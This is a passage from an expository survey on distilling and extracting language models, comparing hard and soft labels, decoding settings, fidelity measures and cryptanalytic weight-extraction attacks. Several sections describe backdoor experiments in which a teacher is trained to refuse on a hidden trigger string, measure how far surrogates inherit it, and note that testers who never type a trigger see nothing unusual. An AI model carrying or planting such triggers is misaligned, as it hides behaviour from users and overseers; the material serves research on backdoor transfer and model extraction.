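The surrogate therefore has to pool draws from similar contexts. A draw after "She poured the milk into the" carries some information about "He poured the tea into the", because the same weights produce both predictions. Pooling is why text-only imitation works with one response per prompt. It also introduces a new error. If the surrogate treats two contexts as alike but the teacher doesn't, the surrogate blurs their predictions together, and more draws from the same prompts don't fix that.

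*Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains* works out the cost when pooling is impossible. *Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains* (2023) considers a teacher with $|S|$ possible inputs and $|A|$ possible labels, and a student that sees $n$ examples. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the best achievable error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{|S||A|}{n}} \ \text{ from hard labels} \qquad\qquad \frac{|S|}{n} \ \text{ from full soft labels}$$

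With soft labels, a single example gives the student the teacher's full distribution for that input, so the only remaining error comes from inputs missing from the training data. With hard labels, the student must also estimate each input's distribution from individual draws. For an error of 0.1 and a vocabulary of 100,000, the formulas give about ten examples per input with soft labels and ten million with hard ones. If the teacher also reports the probability of the token it drew, the number falls between the two. These figures badly overstate the gap for real language models, which make similar predictions in similar contexts and give only a handful of tokens a substantial probability at most positions. The scaling is still informative, because halving the error takes twice as much data with soft labels and four times as much with hard ones.

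An experiment in *Sparse Logit Sampling* (2025), a paper on making distillation more efficient, suggests that sampling noise may be less of a problem in practice. It computes the gradient of a 300-million-parameter model for one batch with full soft labels, then again with approximations of them. With 12 tokens sampled from the teacher at each position, the gradient had the same length as the full one and pointed 4° away from it, because the noise at individual positions mostly cancelled across the batch. A developer who has only the teacher's text gets one sample per position, which would make the noise at least three and a half times larger and put the gradient perhaps 14° off or more. That direction is still usable, and training takes thousands of such steps.

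Noise also varies from one position to the next. Where the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.99, the hard label is nearly identical to the soft one, and the variance of the gradient entry for that token is about a twentieth of its value at 0.7. A single response therefore reveals most of the teacher's probabilities for spelling, grammar and the next digit of a sum, but very little about its probabilities for different openings of a poem.

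### Decoding settings change what the surrogate learns

The argument so far assumes that the text is sampled from the teacher's unmodified distribution, at temperature 1 and without excluding any tokens. Otherwise the surrogate learns the distribution produced by the decoding settings.

At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one. A perfect surrogate would therefore learn about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02 instead of the teacher's 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the developer knows the temperature, they can recover the original probabilities by running the finished surrogate at a temperature of 2, which takes the square roots and rescales them. The estimates are less precise, however, because token C appears in about 2% of draws instead of 10%. Estimating its share to within the same relative margin of 10% takes 5,300 draws instead of 900.

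Greedy decoding, the limit of zero temperature, always picks the most probable token. In the example, the teacher outputs A every time, so repeating the query adds no information. The text shows only that A is the most probable token, and would be the same if A's probability were 0.4 or 0.999 instead of 0.7. Minimising the loss on this text then pushes the surrogate's probability for A towards 1. Suppose it reaches 0.99 and the rest is split evenly between B and C. The KL divergence from the teacher is then 0.79, about nine times larger than before training, even though the surrogate also ranks A first.

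Whether a surrogate needs the teacher's probabilities depends on the goal. *Distilling Double Descent* (2021) suggests why hard predictions can train a classifier as well as soft ones. The teacher's outputs only have to approximate a transformed version of the true class probabilities that preserves the margins between classes, and rounding the top class to 1 and the others to 0 meets that condition. Accuracy depends on which class has the highest probability, and rounding doesn't change that. For the same reason, a developer can use greedy text to train a surrogate to give the same short answers as the teacher, but not to learn how often the teacher would say something else. Kim and Rush's work on translation fits the first case, since they trained students on sentences found by searching for translations the teacher scored highly.

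Some services also exclude the least probable tokens from sampling. A top-k rule draws only from the $k$ most probable tokens, and a top-p rule draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. With $p$ = 0.9, the example loses token C, and A and B rise to 0.78 and 0.22. Unlike a temperature change, this cannot be reversed, because the excluded tokens never appear, however much text is sampled. The gradient experiment in *Sparse Logit Sampling* gives an idea of the size of the bias. Keeping the teacher's 12 most probable tokens, instead of 12 random ones, put the gradient 58° off, and keeping the top 300 still left it 30° off. That experiment truncated stored soft labels rather than text, but text sampled under a top-k rule omits the same tokens.

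A small unbiased sample can be more useful than a larger biased one. For example, some APIs return log-probabilities for the teacher's tokens. Training only on five exact probabilities at each position introduces a bias that training on one random token avoids, even though the five probabilities seem to give much more information. Using both is better because the token supplies an unbiased target and the five probabilities reduce the noise.

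Through an API the developer can often choose the temperature. A chat website makes that choice for its users and seldom publishes it.

### Hidden context

A commercial service usually runs the teacher on more than the user's prompt. The provider may put its own instructions in front of the prompt (a system prompt), let the model write reasoning that the user never sees, or let it call a search engine or a calculator. Call all of this hidden material $h$. The surrogate sees only the prompt $x$ and the earlier visible tokens $y_{<i}$, so the distribution it learns is an average over what $h$ might have been:

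$$P(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) = \sum_h P(h \mid x, y_{<i})\, P(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}, h)$$

A system prompt that never changes does little damage. If it tells the model to answer in under 100 words, the surrogate learns to give short answers without being told to. The developer has then copied the service rather than the underlying model. That may be the intention, but the developer cannot remove the instruction to see what the model does without it.

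A surrogate can learn the wrong probabilities if the provider silently replaces the model during data collection. Suppose this happens halfway through, and the old version opens 90% of its replies with "Sure" while the new one does so 10% of the time. A surrogate trained on all the data learns 50%, which is wrong for both. The first word also gives some evidence of which version wrote a reply, since "Sure" makes the old one likelier, so the surrogate may learn to write like the old version in some replies and like the new one in others. Providers have ordinary reasons to update their models, and a developer who collects text over months may never learn of the change.

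When the teacher's reasoning is hidden, a surrogate can fail to learn the teacher's answers even if the sampled text reveals their probabilities accurately. For example, a teacher asked for 23 × 17 may work through the multiplication privately and then write 391 with near certainty. The sampled answer (the hard label) is then almost as informative as the full probability distribution (the soft label). But the surrogate has to produce 391 immediately after the question, without the working, and a small model may be unable to do so except by memorising the answer.

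If the teacher used a tool to look up tomorrow's weather before answering, the prompt doesn't determine the answer. Training on such replies teaches the surrogate to make things up, because it minimizes its loss by stating a plausible forecast as confidently as the teacher did.

### How much text recovers compared with logits

The theory predicts that soft labels help most when data is scarce and the teacher has several plausible next tokens. Few experiments isolate the effect of soft labels, because most papers compare whole methods. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) trained surrogates on the same teacher responses with and without the logits, as part of a study of backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave.

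In one experiment, the teacher was a Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct model that was fine-tuned to refuse any request ending in the rare string "tq", always with the same sentence. The surrogates were based on the much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and trained on 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained the trigger. One set of surrogates trained with cross-entropy on the teacher's text. A second set trained on the same text with a loss that was half cross-entropy and half KL divergence to the teacher's soft labels. A third set had no teacher and trained on human-written answers, with the refusal sentence supplied for the 150 triggered prompts.

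The main measure is selectivity, the refusal rate on the trigger minus the average refusal rate on six other two-letter strings. All figures are averages over three runs.

| Model | Refuses on the trigger | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 99.5% | 0.005 |
| Surrogate, no teacher | about 10% | 0.013 |
| Surrogate, teacher's text only | 62% | 0.398 |
| Surrogate, text and soft labels | 95% | 0.513 |

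Training on the teacher's text alone recovered 77% of the difference in selectivity between no teacher and full distillation, and about 61% of the difference in refusals on the trigger. In a second setting, with Llama models and the trigger placed randomly in the prompt, it recovered about half of a much smaller difference (0.030 to 0.190).

These percentages don't measure how well text copies a teacher. The teacher refuses on nearly any two-letter ending, so its selectivity is almost zero, and a faithful copy's would be too. Both surrogates are more selective than the teacher. The refusal rate on the trigger is a better measure of how well they copy it, and by that measure the logits still made a large difference.

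The text also may not have passed on the backdoor itself. The triggered prompts had the same refusal in the no-teacher and text-only data, so the gap between those two surrogates comes from the other 2,850 responses. Sumit and colleagues suggest that a related model fits the teacher's prose more easily than human writing (training loss was 0.6 to 1.0 on the teacher's prose and 1.9 to 2.1 on human writing), which may leave the small model more capacity to learn the trigger. The teacher refuses almost every triggered prompt, so its hard and soft labels there are nearly the same. The extra help from logits therefore probably came from lower noise on the ordinary responses, or from the paper's KL term, which flattened both distributions with a temperature of 2.

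Wang and colleagues compared hard and soft labels over a wider range of models. In their main reasoning experiments, each teacher wrote responses to about 66,000 prompts, and they trained the surrogates with low-rank adapters. Scores are averages over four reasoning benchmarks, except in the last row, which uses four coding tests. The last column gives results for surrogates trained on a mix of hard and soft labels.

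| Teacher and surrogate | Before training | Hard labels | Soft labels | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B to 0.5B | 24.99 | 24.76 | 31.20 | 34.46 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B to 1.5B | 41.47 | 42.79 | 46.08 | 47.02 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B to 3B | 44.39 | 52.45 | 51.87 | 55.16 |
| Llama 3, 8B to 1B | 14.40 | 16.42 | 23.25 | 26.27 |
| Gemma 3, 4B to 1B | 9.76 | 11.16 | 14.80 | 15.21 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 6.7B to 1.3B | 42.26 | 44.66 | 46.76 | 47.89 |

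Soft labels beat hard ones in seven of the nine pairs tested, including two that the table omits. Their advantage was largest for the smallest surrogates. Hard labels left the 0.5B Qwen model's average no higher than before training, but raised the 3B model's by about 8 points, slightly more than soft labels did. Hard labels also led, by 54.2 to 53.1, when a 7B coding model taught a 1.5B one.

Some of the gains at the low end of the scale may have little to do with reasoning. The untrained Llama surrogate scored 19.8% on MMLU, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The benchmark required the final answer in a fixed format, which the model was probably failing to produce, so part of what it learned from the teacher may have been how to format an answer.

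### Why a mix of hard and soft labels can do better

The mixed column is odd. Hard and soft labels have the same average gradient, so any mixture of them has it too, and mixing in a noisy version of a signal that the developer already has exactly should not help. But it did in all nine pairs. The mixed loss is

$$\lambda\, \ell_{\text{soft}} + (1-\lambda)\, \ell_{\text{hard}}$$

When Wang and colleagues kept $\lambda$ fixed, they used 0.95 for the Llama pair, where a small weight on hard labels was enough, and 0.1 for DeepSeek-Coder, where hard labels received most of the weight.

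Adding hard labels to soft labels improved the surrogate when it continued from its own tokens. On the teacher's text, the mixed loss left the surrogate further from the teacher than soft labels alone did, so the gain did not come from a better fit to the teacher. Exposure bias, defined here as the surrogate's error on its own text minus its error on the teacher's text, fell by enough to outweigh the worse fit.

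Their explanation divides positions into two kinds. At a "bridge" the next token must be exact, as with the sign in a calculation, where writing − for + ruins everything after it. In a "garden" several tokens would do, as with "excellent" and "great". To define this precisely, they take a context $s$ and a token $a$, force the teacher to write $a$ at that point, and let it continue normally. The quantity $\kappa(a \mid s)$ is how much the surrogate's average error rises as a result, per visit to $s$. A bridge is a context where $\kappa$, added up over all tokens, exceeds a threshold. They then prove a bound:

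$$\text{exposure bias} \le \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\sum_a \kappa(a \mid s)\,|p_a - q_a| + C\Big(\sum_a |p_a - q_a|\Big)^2\Big]$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the surrogate's and the teacher's probabilities in context $s$, and $C$ is a constant. According to the theory, hard labels make the surrogate concentrate its probability on one token, which keeps it away from dangerous tokens at bridges. Soft labels keep its probability spread out, which suits gardens but leaves a little probability on the wrong sign. Mixing hard and soft labels gives some of each benefit.

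The proof depends on strong assumptions, including that training on hard labels makes the surrogate put nearly all its probability on the token the teacher happened to draw. By the unbiasedness argument, this would not happen with enough data, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the two losses are equivalent only in that limit. But most contexts appear only once in a real surrogate's training data, and Wang and colleagues did find that hard labels produced sharper distributions. The hard-label advantage at bridges therefore looks like a useful form of overfitting.

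The proof that a mixed update improves on both pure methods assumes that the soft-label surrogate always gives the sampled token less probability than the teacher does. This can't be true of every token the teacher might have drawn, because both sets of probabilities add up to one. The bound on exposure bias is also too loose to indicate its actual size. Its constant $C$ grows with the square of the response length and the inverse square of the smallest probability that any token receives. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that probability is at most 0.00001, so for a 500-token response $C$ is at least $10^{15}$ times the largest possible loss, which exposure bias can never exceed.

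The experiments are better evidence than the theorem. If hard labels matter most where the teacher is confident, giving them more weight there should help and giving them less should hurt. On the 7B-to-3B Qwen pair, weighting hard labels by the teacher's confidence scored 53.8, while the reverse rule scored 51.8, which was no better than soft labels alone. The same test with entropy in place of confidence gave 54.3 and 51.1.

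Adding an entropy term at every position, bridge or garden, did nearly as well. It raised that pair from 51.9 to 54.5, compared with 55.2 for the mixed loss. Across the four pairs with this control, the entropy term recovered between half and all of the mixed loss's gain. Much of the benefit may therefore come from adjusting the surrogate's overall confidence, and a smaller part from the placement of hard labels.

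The paper also reports an artificial test with a 64-token vocabulary and a scripted teacher, where $\kappa$ can be computed exactly. Hard labels gave lower error than soft labels at bridges in all three domains (0.10 against 0.30 in dialogue, 0.13 against 0.35 in mathematics and 0.26 against 0.33 in code), and soft labels gave lower error in gardens. This agrees with the theory, but the script made the teacher 94% to 98% sure at every high-risk choice and undecided among eight options at every harmless one. It is unclear how often real text follows this pattern, since a language model can be undecided about an important digit and certain about an unimportant word.

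A developer who has only the teacher's text cannot use the mixed loss, because it requires soft labels. Hard labels are less diverse, but their greater reliability can partly compensate, particularly in mathematics and code, where a single wrong token can spoil the answer.

### When soft labels hurt

In *SMolLM*, Jindal and Ju (2026) trained tiny models to write molecules in SMILES. This notation is nearly all bridges rather than gardens, since brackets must match, ring markers must come in pairs and every atom must have a possible number of bonds. Their 206,000-parameter model wrote valid molecules about 98% of the time after training on real examples. Distillation from a teacher's soft labels lowered that by about 8 percentage points, because the KL term spread probability onto tokens that made the string invalid. A better teacher did not help.

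Large-scale pretraining gives a similar result with a different cause. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens of web text, with soft labels from each of 24 teachers. They mixed the soft-label loss with the ordinary loss on the text in several proportions and reported the best proportion for each teacher on each of three kinds of evaluation. Soft labels alone were best in only 2 of the 72 combinations of teacher and evaluation. The best weight on soft labels was typically 0.2 for the weakest teachers and 0.6 to 0.8 for the strongest. These results show that a teacher's full distribution has errors worth correcting, and that a weak teacher's has more of them. They do not show that a teacher's text is better to train on than its logits, because the hard labels were words that people had written, which carry information the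 teacher lacks.

Soft labels can also pass on information that hard labels omit. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) trained a small teacher network to memorise points with random labels from three classes, so there was no pattern to learn. They then trained a second network on 60% of the points and tested it on the rest. It got about 30% right when trained on class labels alone, which is roughly chance, and about 50% when trained on the teacher's soft labels, because the teacher's probabilities near one point depend slightly on what it memorised about the others.

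The same leak can limit what a surrogate learns. In a second experiment, on addition modulo 113, some teachers had memorised their examples without learning to add. Surrogates trained on these teachers' soft labels, flattened with a temperature of 10, recovered memorised answers that were missing from their own training data, in some cases all of them. But they also failed on new sums, as their teachers did. At a temperature of 0.1, where soft labels are practically hard ones, the teacher's failure no longer limited the surrogate, which could learn to add and outperform its teacher if it had enough examples.

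## What counts as a faithful copy

Researchers use different standards for successful imitation, and the same surrogate can meet one and fail another. For example, a surrogate that learns to add when its teacher cannot is a less faithful copy, even though it is a better model.

Suppose a teacher answers 100 test questions and gets 80 right. Surrogate A gets 90 right, including all 80 that the teacher got right, but writes in its own terse style. Surrogate B has memorised the teacher's responses and repeats all 100 word for word, including the 20 mistakes. The table shows which of four common claims hold for each surrogate.

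| Claim | What it requires | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal capability | Solving the tasks at least as well as the teacher | Yes | Yes |
| Fidelity | Outputs that match the teacher's on a chosen set of prompts | In part | Yes |
| Functional equivalence | The same behaviour as the teacher on every possible input | No | Almost certainly not |
| Indistinguishability to a bounded tester | Outputs that a tester with limited queries and computing power cannot tell from the teacher's | No | Yes, on these prompts |

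Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, defined capability, fidelity and functional equivalence for classifiers. Let $T(x)$ and $S(x)$ be the labels that the teacher and the surrogate give to input $x$, let $y$ be the correct label, and let $D$ be the distribution of test inputs:

$$\text{accuracy} = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}[S(x)=y] \qquad \text{fidelity} = \Pr_{x\sim D}[S(x)=T(x)]$$

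Functional equivalence means that $S(x)=T(x)$ for every $x$, whether or not $D$ would ever produce it.

A surrogate with high fidelity to its teacher must also have similar accuracy. If it gives the teacher's answer to 98% of questions, its accuracy is within two percentage points of the teacher's. But a surrogate can match the teacher's accuracy with much lower fidelity. If each gets 80% of the questions right and they never miss the same one, they agree on only 60%.

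A company that wants a cheap product would choose Surrogate A. A security researcher would want a copy that makes the teacher's mistakes, because, as Jagielski and colleagues point out, an input that fools a high-fidelity copy is more likely to fool the original. The researcher needs the copy to match the teacher on new inputs, so memorising 100 responses isn't enough.

Fidelity also depends on how the evaluator measures a match. Two classifier labels are either the same or different, but two texts can give the same final answer in different words. Surrogate A matches the teacher on at least 80 questions if only the final answer counts, and perhaps on none if the wording counts.

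### The same behaviour on every input

Functional equivalence is the strictest standard based on inputs and outputs alone, but it does not require identical weights. Jagielski and colleagues give the example of doubling all the weights into a neuron and halving all the weights out of it, which changes the weights but not the outputs in the kind of network they study.

The definition needs adjusting for a model that samples its text. Diao and colleagues describe a sampled response as a fixed function of the prompt and random noise. The teacher's response to the same prompt changes with the noise, so the teacher would fail a test for identical text even when compared with itself. For a sampled model, functional equivalence has to mean that, for every possible prompt, the surrogate gives each possible response the same probability as the teacher does.

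Testing cannot establish in general that a copy matches the original on every input. Jagielski and colleagues constructed a class of two-layer networks with $3k$ neurons whose output is zero on all but a fraction $p^{-k}$ of inputs, where $p$ is the number of values an input can take. Finding a nonzero output takes on the order of $p^k$ queries, or about $10^{24}$ for 8-bit pixels ($p = 256$) and 30 neurons. They also proved that checking whether two networks are equivalent is NP-hard even given both sets of weights, so no efficient method is known for the worst case. Backdoors in language models pose a similar problem in practice, because a tester who never types the trigger sees nothing unusual.

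Jagielski and colleagues cite a proof that, for deep networks with random weights, any method that learns from noisy aggregate statistics of its data, as ordinary gradient descent does, needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with depth. Trained networks are more regular than random ones, so the proof doesn't show that surrogates must fail. Partly because of the proof, Jagielski and colleagues calculated weights directly when they wanted an exact copy, which they managed for networks with two layers and high-precision outputs.

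### Calculating a small classifier's weights from its labels

Cryptographers have tried to recover the weights directly, treating them as a cipher's secret key. Their early attacks needed the network's raw numerical output. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes the first attack that works from the hard label alone, which here shows only whether the output is above zero.

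The attack relies on the structure of ReLU networks. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero if it isn't. As long as no neuron switches on or off, the whole network is a linear function, $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$.

The attacker starts with two inputs that get different labels, queries the point halfway between them, and keeps halving the gap around the boundary, where $f(x) = 0$. From a gap of 1, about 47 halvings locate the boundary to 14 decimal places. The attacker then changes the first input value, which moves the point off the boundary, and searches for the change in the second that brings it back. If a step of 0.2 in the first needs a step of −0.1 in the second, then $0.2\,w_1 - 0.1\,w_2 = 0$, so $w_2$ is twice $w_1$. Repeating this for each input value gives every weight of the linear piece, up to a common scale. Other pieces,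 with different neurons switched on, give more equations, which the attacker solves to recover the network's weights layer by layer.

The attacker can't see which neurons are on for a given input, so has to try the combinations. With $n$ neurons in $k$ hidden layers, the computation grows as $n \times 2^{n^2+n+k}$. For 100 neurons in a single layer, the exponent would be over 10,000. The largest network that Chen, Dong and colleagues attacked had about 100,000 parameters but only four neurons, since nearly all its weights connected 25,120 inputs to those four. The attack took about 107 million queries, and the copy matched the original on all one million random inputs tested.

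*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) reduced the attack's running time to polynomial. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) then showed in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* that a single neuron that is almost always active can block the attack, and that observing it inactive becomes exponentially harder with depth. They propose recovering such neurons' weights from the next layer.

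Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, were the first to run the complete attack on trained networks using labels alone. Their main advance was a more efficient way to determine which side of a neuron's boundary activates it. In a test with error-free measurements, their method was right for 506 of 510 neurons using 50 boundary samples per neuron, compared with 337 for the earlier method. The full attack copied handwritten-digit and clothing classifiers that had four or six layers of 16 neurons and around 14,000 parameters each. The copies agreed with the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 random inputs.

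Those inputs were random noise rather than pictures of digits or clothes, so the 98% measures fidelity on one unusual distribution. Stronger evidence for equivalence is that the attack recovered every neuron except those that never or rarely switch on. These attacks are improving quickly. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) reports speeding up one bottleneck by several orders of magnitude and extends the approach to LeNet-5, a small image-recognition network.

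### Why this does not carry over to chat models

A developer with text-only access also sees hard labels, but a sampled language model breaks most of the attack's conditions.

The most basic requirement is continuous input, because the search for the boundary moves the input by ever smaller steps. A prompt consists of tokens, and there is no point halfway between "milk" and "tea", so the attacker can't close in on the place where the answer changes.

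The classifier also has to return the same label each time it gets the same prompt. Near a boundary between two tokens, a sampled model returns each about half the time, so one answer doesn't show which side the prompt is on. Setting the temperature to zero removes most of this randomness, but the prompt still can't be changed in small steps.

Cryptanalytic extraction attacks assume fully connected ReLU layers and high-precision arithmetic (64-bit in the work of Chen, Dong and colleagues). Language models have billions of parameters, contain attention and normalisation steps that are not piecewise linear, and commonly run at 16 bits or less. The attacks also assume that the attacker knows the network's architecture. This assumption offers the weakest protection, because *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture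 and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) both aim to remove it.

For chat models, the claims that researchers can test are therefore capability, fidelity and indistinguishability.

### Six ways to copy one teacher

Liu and colleagues compared six extraction methods, each with 1,000 queries, on their Llama pair, a 70B teacher and an 8B surrogate. Four of the methods took their prompts from the same pool, 80% of which came from real chat conversations. The teacher answered at temperature 0.

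The capability score is the unweighted average accuracy on six public tests. For five of them, the surrogate's answer is the listed option to which it gives the highest probability. Only GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, requires the surrogate to write an answer.

To measure fidelity, Liu and colleagues gave the teacher and the surrogate the same 3,000 open-ended prompts and compared each pair of responses with BERTScore. This measure uses a separate language model to turn each token into a vector that reflects its meaning in context. It matches each token with the most similar token in the other text, averages the similarities in each direction, and combines the two averages. Liu and colleagues rescaled the result so that identical texts score 1 and unrelated texts score about 0, sometimes slightly less.

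Rep-4 measures repetition as the share of four-word sequences in a response that repeat an earlier one. If a response has 20 four-word sequences and 15 are distinct, its score is 0.25.

| Method | What the surrogate trains on | Accuracy (%) | Fidelity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | The teacher's whole responses | 61.10 | 0.337 | 0.124 |
| Model Leeching | Only the answer, cut out of each response | 61.05 | 0.073 | 0.055 |
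| QEDKS | Whole responses to prompts grown from three seed questions | 59.10 | 0.349 | 0.119 |
| SODA | The teacher's responses and the surrogate's own | 61.12 | 0.338 | 0.122 |
| LoRD | The teacher's responses and the surrogate's own | 57.41 | 0.289 | 0.188 |
| GAD | The teacher's responses and the surrogate's own | 55.80 | 0.148 | 0.563 |

SeqKD and Model Leeching differ by 0.05 points in accuracy, but SeqKD's fidelity is more than four times as high. Model Leeching produces a model that resembles Surrogate A because it discards the teacher's explanations and phrasing before training. Its output also has the least repetition, but short answers leave little room for repetition, so Rep-4 does not measure imitation.

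The average accuracy doesn't show the large differences between tests. Model Leeching beat SeqKD on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 63.35 to 58.64, but lost on GSM8K by 77.48 to 84.84. Training on answers alone probably discourages a model from writing out the steps that help with arithmetic. GAD had the best GSM8K score (86.05) and the worst MMLU score (35.10).

Small gaps in this table mean little. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues trained SeqKD on the same pair of models with the same budget and got 58.29% accuracy and a fidelity of 0.374. That accuracy differs from SeqKD's accuracy in the table by more than the gap between SeqKD and QEDKS.

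### What more queries did

Liu and colleagues repeated the test for four of the methods with 100 and 10,000 queries. Each smaller set of pool prompts was a subset of the larger ones.

| Method | Accuracy at 100 / 1,000 / 10,000 | Fidelity at 100 / 1,000 / 10,000 | Repetition at 100 / 1,000 / 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 60.70 / 61.10 / 60.54 | 0.343 / 0.337 / 0.139 | 0.121 / 0.124 / 0.464 |
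| Model Leeching | 61.68 / 61.05 / 56.30 | 0.337 / 0.073 / −0.009 | 0.122 / 0.055 / 0.048 |
| QEDKS | 59.88 / 59.10 / 57.69 | 0.350 / 0.349 / 0.350 | 0.123 / 0.119 / 0.123 |
| SODA | 60.86 / 61.12 / 61.44 | 0.344 / 0.338 / 0.159 | 0.122 / 0.122 / 0.406 |

More data did not consistently help. Only SODA's accuracy rose with each increase in data, by less than a point overall, and no method's fidelity was higher at 10,000 queries than at 100.

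At 100 queries, all four methods have nearly the same fidelity and repetition, although they train on very different data. With its settings, SeqKD updates the weights only about three times when trained on 100 responses and about 31 times when trained on 1,000. These surrogates probably barely differ from the original 8B model, which already resembles the 70B teacher because Meta trained both as assistants in the same family. Liu and colleagues report no score for the untouched 8B model, so we can't tell from the table how much of the 0.337 came from imitation.

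Their results with another pair suggest that it was not much. SeqKD reached a fidelity of −0.019, about the score of unrelated text, when it trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model without instruction training, on 1,000 responses from a 72B Qwen teacher. *Asking Back* (2026), a study of whether habits planted in a teacher pass to its surrogates, used base models because an instruction-tuned surrogate may already have the habits under test.

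At 10,000 queries, SeqKD's accuracy held steady but its responses deteriorated, with nearly half of their four-word sequences repeated. Both can happen because five of the six accuracy tests don't require the surrogate to write text. SODA's decline also comes from this deterioration, since it starts from the SeqKD surrogate. Liu and colleagues attribute the differences between methods to how each one collects and uses its data, but they don't isolate the cause of the repetition.

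BERTScore can be misleading too. "Take 5 mg" and "Take 50 mg" would score as close matches, and an equally good answer with a different structure would lose points. It also doesn't measure whether a reader would notice a difference without the teacher's response for comparison.

### A game between a tester and two models

Hasan (2026), in *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation*, asks whether a tester can tell which model wrote a response, an approach borrowed from cryptography. In the game, a challenger secretly picks the teacher or the surrogate by flipping a coin, $b$. The tester sends up to $q$ prompts, sees the chosen model's responses, and guesses $b'$. The tester's advantage is

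$$\text{Adv} = \left|\Pr[b' = b] - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

A tester's advantage is its probability of correctly guessing whether it is querying the surrogate or the original model, minus 0.5, when each is equally likely. Pure guessing gives 0 and always being right gives 0.5. A surrogate is indistinguishable to within $\epsilon$ if no tester in a stated class, with at most $q$ queries and computing budget $t$, has an advantage above $\epsilon$. The claim is always relative to a distribution of prompts.

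Nobody can try every tester, so Hasan takes the highest advantage among those tried. A high figure proves that the two models differ detectably, but a low one may only mean that the testers were weak.

Hasan built 5,000 prompts from templates in ten categories, including coding, summarisation, safety-sensitive questions, contradictory instructions and prompts with typos. Hasan trained a 0.5B Qwen2.5 surrogate to imitate a 3B Qwen2.5 teacher, and a 1B Llama 3.2 surrogate to imitate a 3B Llama 3.2 teacher. Each surrogate trained on its teacher's responses to 4,000 of the prompts. Hasan tested the surrogates on the other 1,000 prompts both before and after training, which provides a baseline that Liu and colleagues' comparison lacked.

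| Measure | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of meaning | 0.788 | 0.862 | 0.814 | 0.874 |
| Advantage of a DistilBERT classifier | 0.278 | 0.098 | 0.149 | 0.045 |
| Advantage of a RoBERTa classifier | 0.084 | 0.053 | 0.157 | 0.001 |
| Advantage of a pairwise judge | 0.158 | 0.081 | not tested | not tested |

The similarity score measures the angle between two vectors, one representing the teacher's whole response and the other the surrogate's. The classifiers are small language models that Hasan trained to predict, from a prompt and response, whether the teacher or the surrogate wrote the response. The judge, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, received both responses to a prompt and labeled one as the teacher's.

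Judges often favour whichever response comes first, so Hasan showed each pair in both orders and kept only the pairs where the judge picked the same response both times. The judge did so for 64.4% of pairs before training and 53.4% after. The reported advantages cover only those pairs. If we count the discarded pairs as random guesses, the judge's advantage over all the prompts falls from about 0.10 to 0.04.

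An advantage of 0.081 applies to a single prompt, and a tester can do better by combining results from many. Suppose the same model wrote the first response in every pair, and the tester took a majority vote. At 58.1% accuracy per usable pair, and if the errors were independent, about 190 prompts would be enough to identify the teacher 95% of the time. The definition includes the query limit $q$ because a surrogate that passes for its teacher on one prompt may not do so over many.

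The judge found the largest remaining differences in prompts about style and format, prompts with typos or other noise, technical questions, and coding. Its guesses were closer to chance on general questions, summaries, ambiguous requests and safety-sensitive prompts. The classifiers, by contrast, were most accurate on safety-sensitive prompts for Qwen, at 58.3%.

The classifiers' results by category deserve little weight. Thirteen of the twenty accuracies are exactly 50%, the score a classifier gets when it assigns the same label to every response. Such a classifier has failed to learn the task, but perfect imitation would also produce a score of 50%. The RoBERTa result for Llama (49.9% after training) may have the same explanation.

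A surrogate's answers can be similar in meaning to its teacher's even when the two differ on what they refuse. The best-trained Qwen surrogates agreed with their teacher about 87% of the time on whether to refuse or give a guarded answer, and this figure hardly changed as the training data grew.

Hasan also tested whether a developer should choose the prompts on which the surrogate and the teacher disagree most. The baseline was stratified random sampling, which picks prompts at random but keeps each category's proportion.

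| Queries | Stratified random | Largest disagreement overall | Largest disagreement within each category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.834 | 0.836 | not tested |
| 1,000 | 0.845 | 0.845 | 0.846 |
| 2,000 | 0.853 | 0.852 | 0.851 |
| 4,000 | 0.863 | 0.860 | 0.862 |

The figures for Qwen measure similarity of meaning. Choosing queries by disagreement did not reliably beat random sampling. At 1,000 queries, choosing them within categories helped with one habit, the use of bullet points, raising agreement from 94% to 97%, but the gain disappeared at larger budgets.

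There were only 4,000 training prompts, so every strategy should have used all of them at a budget of 4,000. The differences in the last row would therefore come from chance variation in training, and the gaps at smaller budgets are no larger. Hasan suggests that prompts with large disagreement tend to be outliers, so choosing them leaves less of the budget for ordinary requests.

In this study, similarity rose with every increase in data, unlike in the benchmark by Liu and colleagues. The two studies used different models, training settings and measures, so the collapse at 10,000 queries in that benchmark may be specific to its setup.

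### The biases of automated judges

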